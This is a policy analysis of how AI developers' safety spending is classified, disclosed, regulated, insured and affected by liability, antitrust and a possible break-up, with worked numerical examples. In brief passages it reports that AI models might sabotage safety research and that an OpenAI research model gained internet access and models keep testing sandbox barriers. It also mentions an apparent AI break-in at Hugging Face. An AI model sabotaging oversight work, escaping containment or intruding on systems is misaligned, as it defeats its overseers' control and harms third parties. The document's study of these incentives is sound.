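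The figures a company does report can also affect its incentives. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes a measure that Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of computing. It was 2.08 in the second quarter. If a new monitor had added 5 per cent to computing costs and brought in no revenue, the figure would have been 1.98. Spending the same amount on idle chips would have lowered it equally. Managers who want to impress investors with this measure therefore have a small reason to prefer safety work that uses staff rather than computing power.

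The text of the prospectus is more informative about motives than the accounts are, but it supports all three of the categories that economists have studied. First, Anthropic describes safety as something customers want. According to a ChatGPT-written summary of the prospectus in *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its work on safety and interpretability helps it win the trust of businesses. A machine-written summary is weak evidence for the exact wording, though Anthropic could be expected to make the claim.

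Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic describes safety work as research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic worries that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could sabotage this work or weaken the training of later models. If so, a firm that saves money by automating its safety research may need to spend some of the savings on checking the results.

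Anthropic also describes safety as protection against ruin. It warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic could hardly hold enough capital to cover such a loss itself, so it must rely on prevention.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a further reason for safety spending that fits none of the three categories. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form allows its directors to protect outsiders even when doing so earns the company nothing. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight each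 interest should get, so a board could spend very little on outsiders and still claim to have considered them.

A prospectus is also poor evidence of a company's motives. The company wants to sell shares and avoid being sued by the buyers, so it has reason to list every danger it can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. The law also directs companies to focus on the people who buy the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else.

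Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the prospectus understates how much of its spending comes from conviction. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic described its plans accurately to investors, who could sue it, and elsewhere exaggerated its willingness to make sacrifices. The text of the prospectus is consistent with both explanations, so it can't be used to decide between them.

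### Costs that never reach the accounts

Accountants record what a company pays for, but not the sales it chose not to make. If Anthropic banned a dangerous customer who paid $10 million a year, its accounts would show $10 million less revenue and no expense for safety. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial rules, so not all the revenue lost by banning them would count as safety spending.

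Accounts also omit the cost of delay. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Anthropic put off the first stage of training a frontier model for more than a month to improve protection against theft of its weights. The accounts would include the security staff's salaries but not the profits forgone by having the model a month later.

Anthropic may soon face more costs of this kind. When it amended its prospectus on 2 November, it added a warning that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Reaching the threshold, which concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress, would trigger additional safety rules. Anthropic thus presents its safety policy to investors as a possible burden on the business, in the same document that presents safety as an attraction for customers.

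The amendment does give separate figures for some costs. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Companies tend to single out items that explain a change in their results, so safety spending could be large and still go unmentioned if it rose in line with everything else.

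### How much money and how many people

Outside estimates don't show safety spending separately either. Epoch AI, which researches the AI industry, divides companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. For Anthropic in 2025, it relied on press reports from late that year, which put total expenses at about $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion went on training models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and all other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate. Safety spending was presumably spread across all three amounts.

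Later figures leave just as wide a range. Suppose that half of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 served customers and half went on training and research. Filters that add 1 per cent to the cost of serving customers, as the company's newer classifiers do, would have cost about $50 million for the quarter. If Anthropic also monitored training and research as heavily as OpenAI monitors its own models, using a fifth as much computing power as the work itself, the monitoring would have cost about $800 million. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer to the true cost, and either would fit easily within a line of $9.9 billion.

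Headcounts are not much better. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working mainly on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. She called the estimate rough, and thought that investment in safety roles seemed negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

Her comparison is probably right about the general imbalance, but a headcount of specialists can be misleading. Four hundred engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety do as much safety work as a hundred full-time specialists, yet none of them would be counted. Staff also move between teams, as they did at Anthropic before the launch of Fable 5. If AI models do a growing share of safety research, a company could do more of it with fewer researchers, and spending would shift from salaries to computing.

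American disclosure rules may not reveal much about safety spending. ASC 730 requires companies to disclose their total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose. A newer rule, which first applies to accounts for 2027, will require them to split expense lines into items such as pay and depreciation. Investors will then know more about what a company spends on staff, but not how many of them work on safety.

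Another rule comes closer to covering safety spending. Companies must disclose significant expenses that their top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, regularly sees as part of the figures on a division's profit. If a developer's chief executive received a large figure for safety every month, the company might have to publish it. A company that wants to keep the figure private therefore has a reason not to calculate it, but then its managers would not know the figure either.

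### Regulators and the language of risk

Governments have mostly adopted methods from risk control. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

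"Internal control" is an accounting term. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud, Congress required listed companies to assess the controls that keep their financial reports accurate, and made the larger ones pay an outside auditor to check. Those auditors could use a published framework that was already ten years old. The AI companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start without knowing what counts as a pass. The companies will also choose their own auditors.

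The commitments that Reuters describes concern a company's organisation rather than its spending. A company with forty safety researchers in four departments could put them under one manager and announce an internal safety team without hiring any more researchers. That might still be a real improvement if the manager can stop a release, as a strong chief risk officer can in a bank.

According to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged. A spreadsheet tool that counted as AI before the order now counts as "Super Intelligence", but the new label has no consequences.

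The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into much more detail. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers that sign have to assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

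In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means the danger that a model's capabilities will harm public health, security or society on a large scale. The phrase comes from prudential regulation, where it means the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others and bring down the financial system. Under the Act, a model that could help cause an epidemic would pose a systemic risk even if its developer remained profitable. The term there refers mostly to what economists call outsider harm, so the wording is no reason to expect profitable developers to control the risk for their own sake, as profitable banks are supposed to.

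The code also divides responsibility for risk as banks do, much like Schuett's three lines of defence. Signatories must give the people responsible appropriate staff, money and computing power. The code understandably sets no minimum, because companies would be tempted to meet a fixed percentage by relabelling other spending. But a regulator can do little to enforce "appropriate" unless the shortage is obvious.

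OpenAI describes its own practice in similar terms in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The company reports pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Similarly, a bank's risk managers cut off a trader who has exceeded his limits.

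OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Safety cases come from engineering rather than banking. British regulators made offshore oil companies write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has to argue that a rig is safe before using it. OpenAI, however, both writes and judges its own safety cases, unless an outsider has the power to reject one.

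OpenAI's review of a model before staff use it is the best evidence that the company's safety spending is more than spending on product quality. The model has no customers at that stage, so the review can't directly reassure any. It protects OpenAI and the people the model might attack. "Risk control" describes the review well, but OpenAI could be acting from fear of regulators, fear of lawsuits or concern for the public, and it would describe the review in the same words in each case.

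### What a court asks

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This argument follows negligence law, under which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent harm it should have foreseen. The suit is less than three weeks old, so a ruling on its merits is probably a long way off.

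In a negligence case, safety spending is evidence of care. A developer that can show it tested its sandboxes thoroughly has a better defence than one that can't, even after the same accident. The defence is weaker if managers knew of a cheap precaution and turned it down. It doesn't matter whether the company's accountants called the testing research or a running cost.

If courts treated later precautions as proof of earlier negligence, they could discourage companies from improving their safeguards after an accident. American courts therefore generally refuse to accept them as such proof, and California has its own rule to the same effect. OpenAI can cut its training systems off from the internet without giving the state proof that it was careless in July. On the question of fault, safety spending counts as evidence of care mainly when it comes before an accident.

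Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a developer's liability depends on how safe its product is, not on how much it spent on safety. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

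The directive lets anyone injured by a product claim, not only customers, so even a passer-by who has never heard of the company is covered. It therefore makes a developer pay for some harm to outsiders that buyers would never have paid to prevent. It also stops a developer from escaping liability just because a third party, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage by exploiting a flaw.

The directive has large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property and data that people use only for work don't count. A company like Hugging Face could not claim if an AI agent broke into its systems, and a translator whose wages had fallen could not claim either. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew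 it in 2025.

A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. Published safety research therefore has an unusual spillover on rivals' liability. If one developer publishes a method for detecting deceptive models, its rivals will find it harder to argue that deception was undiscoverable, and they may have to adopt the method even if their customers don't care about it. For the same reason, a developer that fears lawsuits might prefer that certain tests were never invented. Neither Arrow nor Schumpeter considered this incentive against research.

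American courts have been less definite about whether AI is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user go ahead against Character.AI, which made chatbots that played fictional characters. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its output. This early ruling does not bind other courts, and its distinction would be hard to apply to safety training, which changes a model's design in order to change its output.

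### What a label can show

Accountants, regulators and courts can easily disagree about how to classify the same piece of work, such as when a developer invents a detector for dangerous requests and then runs it on its customers' traffic.

| Rule | What it asks | Inventing the detector | Running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC 730 | Does the work seek new knowledge or a new design? | Research and development | Probably an ordinary running cost |
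| US research credit | Is it an experiment to improve a product? | Qualifies if done in the United States | Does not qualify |
| White House accord | Does the company have adequate controls? | Probably outside the standards | Probably a control |
| Negligence | Did the company take reasonable care? | Helps only if the company uses the detector | Evidence of care |
| EU product liability | Is the product as safe as people may expect? | May weaken other developers' defences | Helps only if it makes the product safer |

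The classification affects what the developer gains from the work. The tax credit lowers the cost of inventing the detector but not of running it, so a developer that responded only to the credit would invent many detectors and use few of them. Under negligence law, the developer benefits from running the detector but gains little from an invention that stays in the laboratory.

None of these classifications shows why the developer did the work. It would claim the tax credit whether it had built the detector to please customers, to avoid a shutdown or because its founders feared their own models. Changes in spending after an incentive changes are better evidence of motive. If a profitable developer had cut its safety experiments when tax rules made research more expensive in 2022, and expanded them again in 2025, tax would probably have been part of the reason. If it had continued them throughout,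 it must have had another reason. Checking this would require several years of safety spending figures that use the same definition, and no leading developer publishes them.

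## How policy shifts the category and what a break-up would change

The same safety work can belong to different categories in different countries. Suppose a developer builds a filter that stops its model from helping criminals defraud strangers. If the victims can't sue the developer, the filter protects outsiders and earns the developer almost nothing. If they can sue, the filter also saves the developer money in court, which makes it risk control. If an independent laboratory publishes how well each developer's filter works, and banks use the results to choose a supplier, the filter becomes part of product quality.

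The category therefore depends on courts, insurers and testers as well as on the spending itself. A new law can change which category AI safety spending belongs to, which weakens any argument that takes the category as given. A government planning to break up a developer can also change the developer's return on safety spending at the same time.

### Making the developer pay

Liability is the most direct way to turn harm to outsiders into a developer's own loss, but it works only up to what the developer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He can lose at most $30,000, so he takes too little care and may take up a dangerous activity he would avoid if he had to pay in full.

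The legal rule affects how serious this problem is. Suppose a developer with $4 billion in assets could cause $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would cut the chance of this from 1 per cent to half a per cent. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless, but it can pay at most $4 billion. The precaution therefore saves it only $20 million in expected payments, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that took proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. The precaution then saves the full $40 million it would otherwise expect to pay, so the developer takes it.

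With $2 billion in assets, the developer would refuse under either rule. Splitting the $4 billion company into two equal ones could therefore remove the incentive without any change in the law, if each successor could still do $10 billion of harm. The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which is hard when developers themselves disagree about it.

Shavell considers several remedies. A government could bar companies from dangerous work unless they have enough assets, but this would exclude some that could easily pay for the expected harm, though not the worst case. In AI, it would also keep out small developers and so make the market more concentrated. Courts could extend liability to a parent company that controls the risk and has money of its own. Or a regulator could require the precaution. The developer's assets, profits and rivals would then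 matter much less, but the regulator would have to know which precautions to require.

### What compulsory insurance adds

Companies with few assets have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of his premium would pay for harm he would never have had to pay for otherwise. Compulsory insurance makes him pay for that harm in advance.

He also takes the right amount of care, Shavell finds, if the insurer can observe his precautions and charge less for them. If it can't, full insurance may make him more careless than no insurance would, because he no longer risks even his own $30,000. An AI insurer could probably check the locks on a data centre, but would find it much harder to check whether staff take a monitor's warnings seriously. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that asset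 requirements may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to developers of the most advanced AI models. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance could make these developers safer, though not mainly for Shavell's reason. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, an amount that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay themselves. Many start-ups plausibly could not. His figures date from mid-2025, when it was doubtful that Anthropic could pay $20 billion, but it easily could now.

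Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, to research that benefits rivals, and to the reputation that all developers share. An insurer doesn't care which developer wins the race, so it could insist on precautions that a developer in a hurry would skip. Lower premiums alone would achieve much less. Trout suggests policies of $2 billion or more. If a programme removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion claim, a fair premium would fall by only $2 million, and no developer would spend $100 million on the programme to save that. The insurer would have to make the programme a condition of cover, or pay for some of the safety research itself.

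The law Trout prefers would apply only to the few leading developers and only to specified catastrophes. It would also stop them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Insurers told him they would charge perhaps 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide more expensive cover if they didn't.

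American nuclear operators have a mutual insurer of this kind. To buy its cover, an operator must belong to the industry's inspection body, whose findings affect premiums. But the industry created both organisations only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which happened even though the operators already had liability insurance from ordinary insurers.

A mutual would be especially useful after a break-up, because one organisation could pay for research that all its members used. The government could then split up the developers without splitting up their safety research. But Trout warns that under negligence law a monopoly insurer might not want better safety methods, since they could raise the standard of care that courts expect from its customers.

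### Letting buyers compare safety

Car buyers can't crash several models to see which protects them best, so American car insurers fund an institute that publishes crash ratings. Buyers have some reason to trust the ratings because insurers pay for crashes. Trout thinks AI insurers could play a similar role.

Certification can greatly reduce the profit a firm needs to stay honest. In the earlier example of reputation, the firm needed a margin of $200 a unit when only a rare accident would expose a cut in quality. If an annual inspection has an even chance of exposing it, a margin of 40 cents is enough. Fierce price competition would eliminate a $200 margin but might well leave one of 40 cents. A government that introduced credible inspections could therefore worry less about rivals eroding developers' profits, and buyers would find those rivals more useful.

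Several insurers and start-ups already sell insurance for AI products, which buyers can also take as a sign that somebody has checked them. So far these policies cover small and medium-sized accidents, mostly ones that harm customers. Certification would do less to encourage protection against the theft of model weights, because a hospital could know which developer had better security and still choose the cheaper one. Ratings could also encourage safetywashing if the tests behind them mostly measure capability.

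### Paying for knowledge that others use

Liability and certification raise a developer's return from safety work, while grants and tax credits lower its cost. Grants and tax credits suit research best because its benefits spill over to others. Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory safety research, and he doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI.

A subsidy can also pay for work that the developer would have done anyway. The $100 million programme from the start of this report was already profitable, returning $110 million, so a 15 per cent tax credit would have given the developer $15 million without making anyone safer. A grant for a particular project avoids some of this waste if officials can tell which projects developers would not fund themselves.

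Developers could also share the cost of research that benefits them all, at no expense to the taxpayer, but antitrust law is an obstacle.

### When joint safety work looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) worries more about the fear of being sued, which can deter developers from work that a court would allow, than about developers losing such cases. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit.

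An agreement to pause development carries more legal risk than joint testing. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, if one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers would stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. If each developer decides independently to stop, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If the law requires them to stop, they don't violate antitrust law by obeying it. But if they sign a contract to stop, a court may treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Giving the decision to an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen their defence but not guarantee that they would win.

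Courts have good reason to be suspicious when developers agree to a safety pause, because a court can't tell a genuine pause from a cartel by looking at profits. In the earlier example of two developers racing to release a product, both would have earned more if both had waited, and the public could have been safer. The members of an ordinary cartel also earn more by holding back products.

Felstead's remedies mostly build on existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber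 threats. Alternatively, developers could ask the Justice Department to review a proposal in advance, or the government could restore the guidance on collaboration that it withdrew in December 2024.

The old guidance presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the partners together held at most 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI had an estimated 57 per cent of business use between them in 2025, so they would have failed the first test. If the government restored these rules, a break-up could make joint research easier to defend, because the partners would be smaller and would leave more independent rivals.

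In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the developers asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", which implies that the developers want to keep competitors out. Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

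Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But the legal risk is real, because a lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) already accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown.

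In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. He is probably right about research and testing, but existing law helps least with an agreed slowdown, which is what the companies want to protect.

### The $100 million programme after a break-up

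Suppose the government splits up the developer with the $100 million programme, and each successor has a franchise value of $25 billion, half the original. The programme still removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ruinous accident, which would cost the successor its franchise value and $10 billion in damages. The programme's risk-control value is therefore one thousandth of $35 billion, or $35 million. If the quality and research values stay at $30 million and $20 million, the total is $85 million, which is less than the programme costs, so the successor drops it.

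Other changes could rescue the programme or make it even less attractive (amounts in millions of dollars):

| What else changes | Risk control | Quality | Research | Total | Does the firm fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 30 | 20 | 85 | No |
| Buyers can compare safety and pay twice the premium | 35 | 60 | 20 | 115 | Yes |
| Knowledge leaks to rivals and its value to the firm halves | 35 | 30 | 10 | 75 | No |
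| Enforceable damages rise to $40 billion | 65 | 30 | 20 | 115 | Yes |

The first row's assumptions favor the break-up, because a successor with half the customers would probably earn less than $30 million extra from safety unless each customer paid more. If the $30 million halved too, the total would be only $70 million.

Knowledge that leaks from a firm's safety programme may hurt the firm but benefit the public, because rivals can use it to make their own models safer. The case for a grant is strongest when the prospect of leaks would lead the firm to cancel the programme, since then nobody would get the knowledge.

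Higher damages help only if the successor can pay them. The accident would destroy its franchise value, so victims would have to collect the $40 billion from its other assets and its insurance. Suppose it has $20 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance, about the most that Trout thinks it could buy. If the insurer recognises the programme and lowers the premium by the full $20 million fall in expected claims, the total is still $115 million. If the insurer can't observe the programme, the successor counts only the $20 billion it would pay from its own assets. The total then falls to $95 million and the successor drops the programme, even though victims are still legally entitled to $40 billion.

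Two successors might also share the programme. If the same work protected both companies' models, each would pay $50 million. Neither could use the programme to win customers from the other, but each would still get back $55 million from risk control and research even if the quality value fell to zero. A joint programme could therefore continue after a break-up even if two separate ones would not, so the government should settle whether antitrust law allows a joint programme before it splits the company.

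The table leaves out delay. If the programme also postponed a release, the successor might drop it even with a return of $115 million.

### Splitting rivals or separating layers

A government could also separate the layers of a company instead of creating more rivals. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power and develops models. The government could split Google's model business into two competitors, or keep it whole and separate it from the chip and cloud businesses.

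Dividing the model business would give buyers another choice and reduce the profits each successor had to protect, so it could change every term in the formula. Separating the layers would leave the number of model developers unchanged, so buyers would have no more choice at first, and the quality term would probably change very little.

But the risk-control term would fall. As long as Google is one company, a catastrophe caused by its model could also drive away cloud customers, and victims may be able to claim against much of its wealth. A separate model company would have less to lose from the same accident. Extending liability to cloud providers, along the lines of Shavell's remedy, could restore some of the incentive. A cloud company liable for harm done by models on its machines would have reason to demand precautions from every developer it served.

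Separation could also raise the cost of safety. An integrated company can run a monitor on idle machines for little more than the price of the electricity, while a separate developer has to pay the cloud company's price. If half of the $100 million programme is computing and the cloud company adds a 30 per cent markup, the programme costs $115 million, more than the $110 million it returned before the break-up. This disadvantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the integrated company then gives up rental income on every machine it uses for monitoring.

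A break-up could help or hurt research. Chip designers and the engineers who train models may find it harder to work together on security built into the hardware. But a cloud company with no model of its own has less reason to keep a safety method from its customers' rivals. Over time, separation might also bring in new developers by giving them chips on equal terms, which would increase competition. Neither kind of split would affect the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Felstead notes has a near monopoly on advanced chips.

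### If nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that no competition authority could measure the real figures, especially how much the programme reduces the chance of an accident. If the programme removed a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin, it would return $56 million before the break-up and $53.5 million afterwards, so the developer would not fund it in either case. If it removed a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would return $650 million before and $400 million afterwards, and the developer would fund it in both cases.

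With nothing else changed, the break-up reverses the decision only if the programme removes a chance of between about one in 1,200 and one in 700. This range is narrow, and nobody could say whether a real programme falls inside it. But a developer has many programmes with different costs and benefits, and some will be close to the point where the decision changes. The calculation therefore suggests that a break-up would end marginal programmes and leave the most and least worthwhile ones unaffected, though it can't show how many are marginal.

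After the break-up, the programme is $15 million short of paying for itself. Buyers could close the gap by paying 50 per cent more for safety, or courts could do so by making $25 billion of damages enforceable instead of $10 billion. A 15 per cent subsidy would also be enough, but the existing American research credit would not, since it is worth about 7 per cent even if all the work qualifies.

The authority may never know a developer's franchise value precisely, but it could find out whether buyers have any reliable way to compare safety, whether the successor companies could pay large damages, and whether they may lawfully share research. If the answer to all three is no, it should expect the break-up to end some safety programmes, and it could address at least one of those problems before splitting the company.
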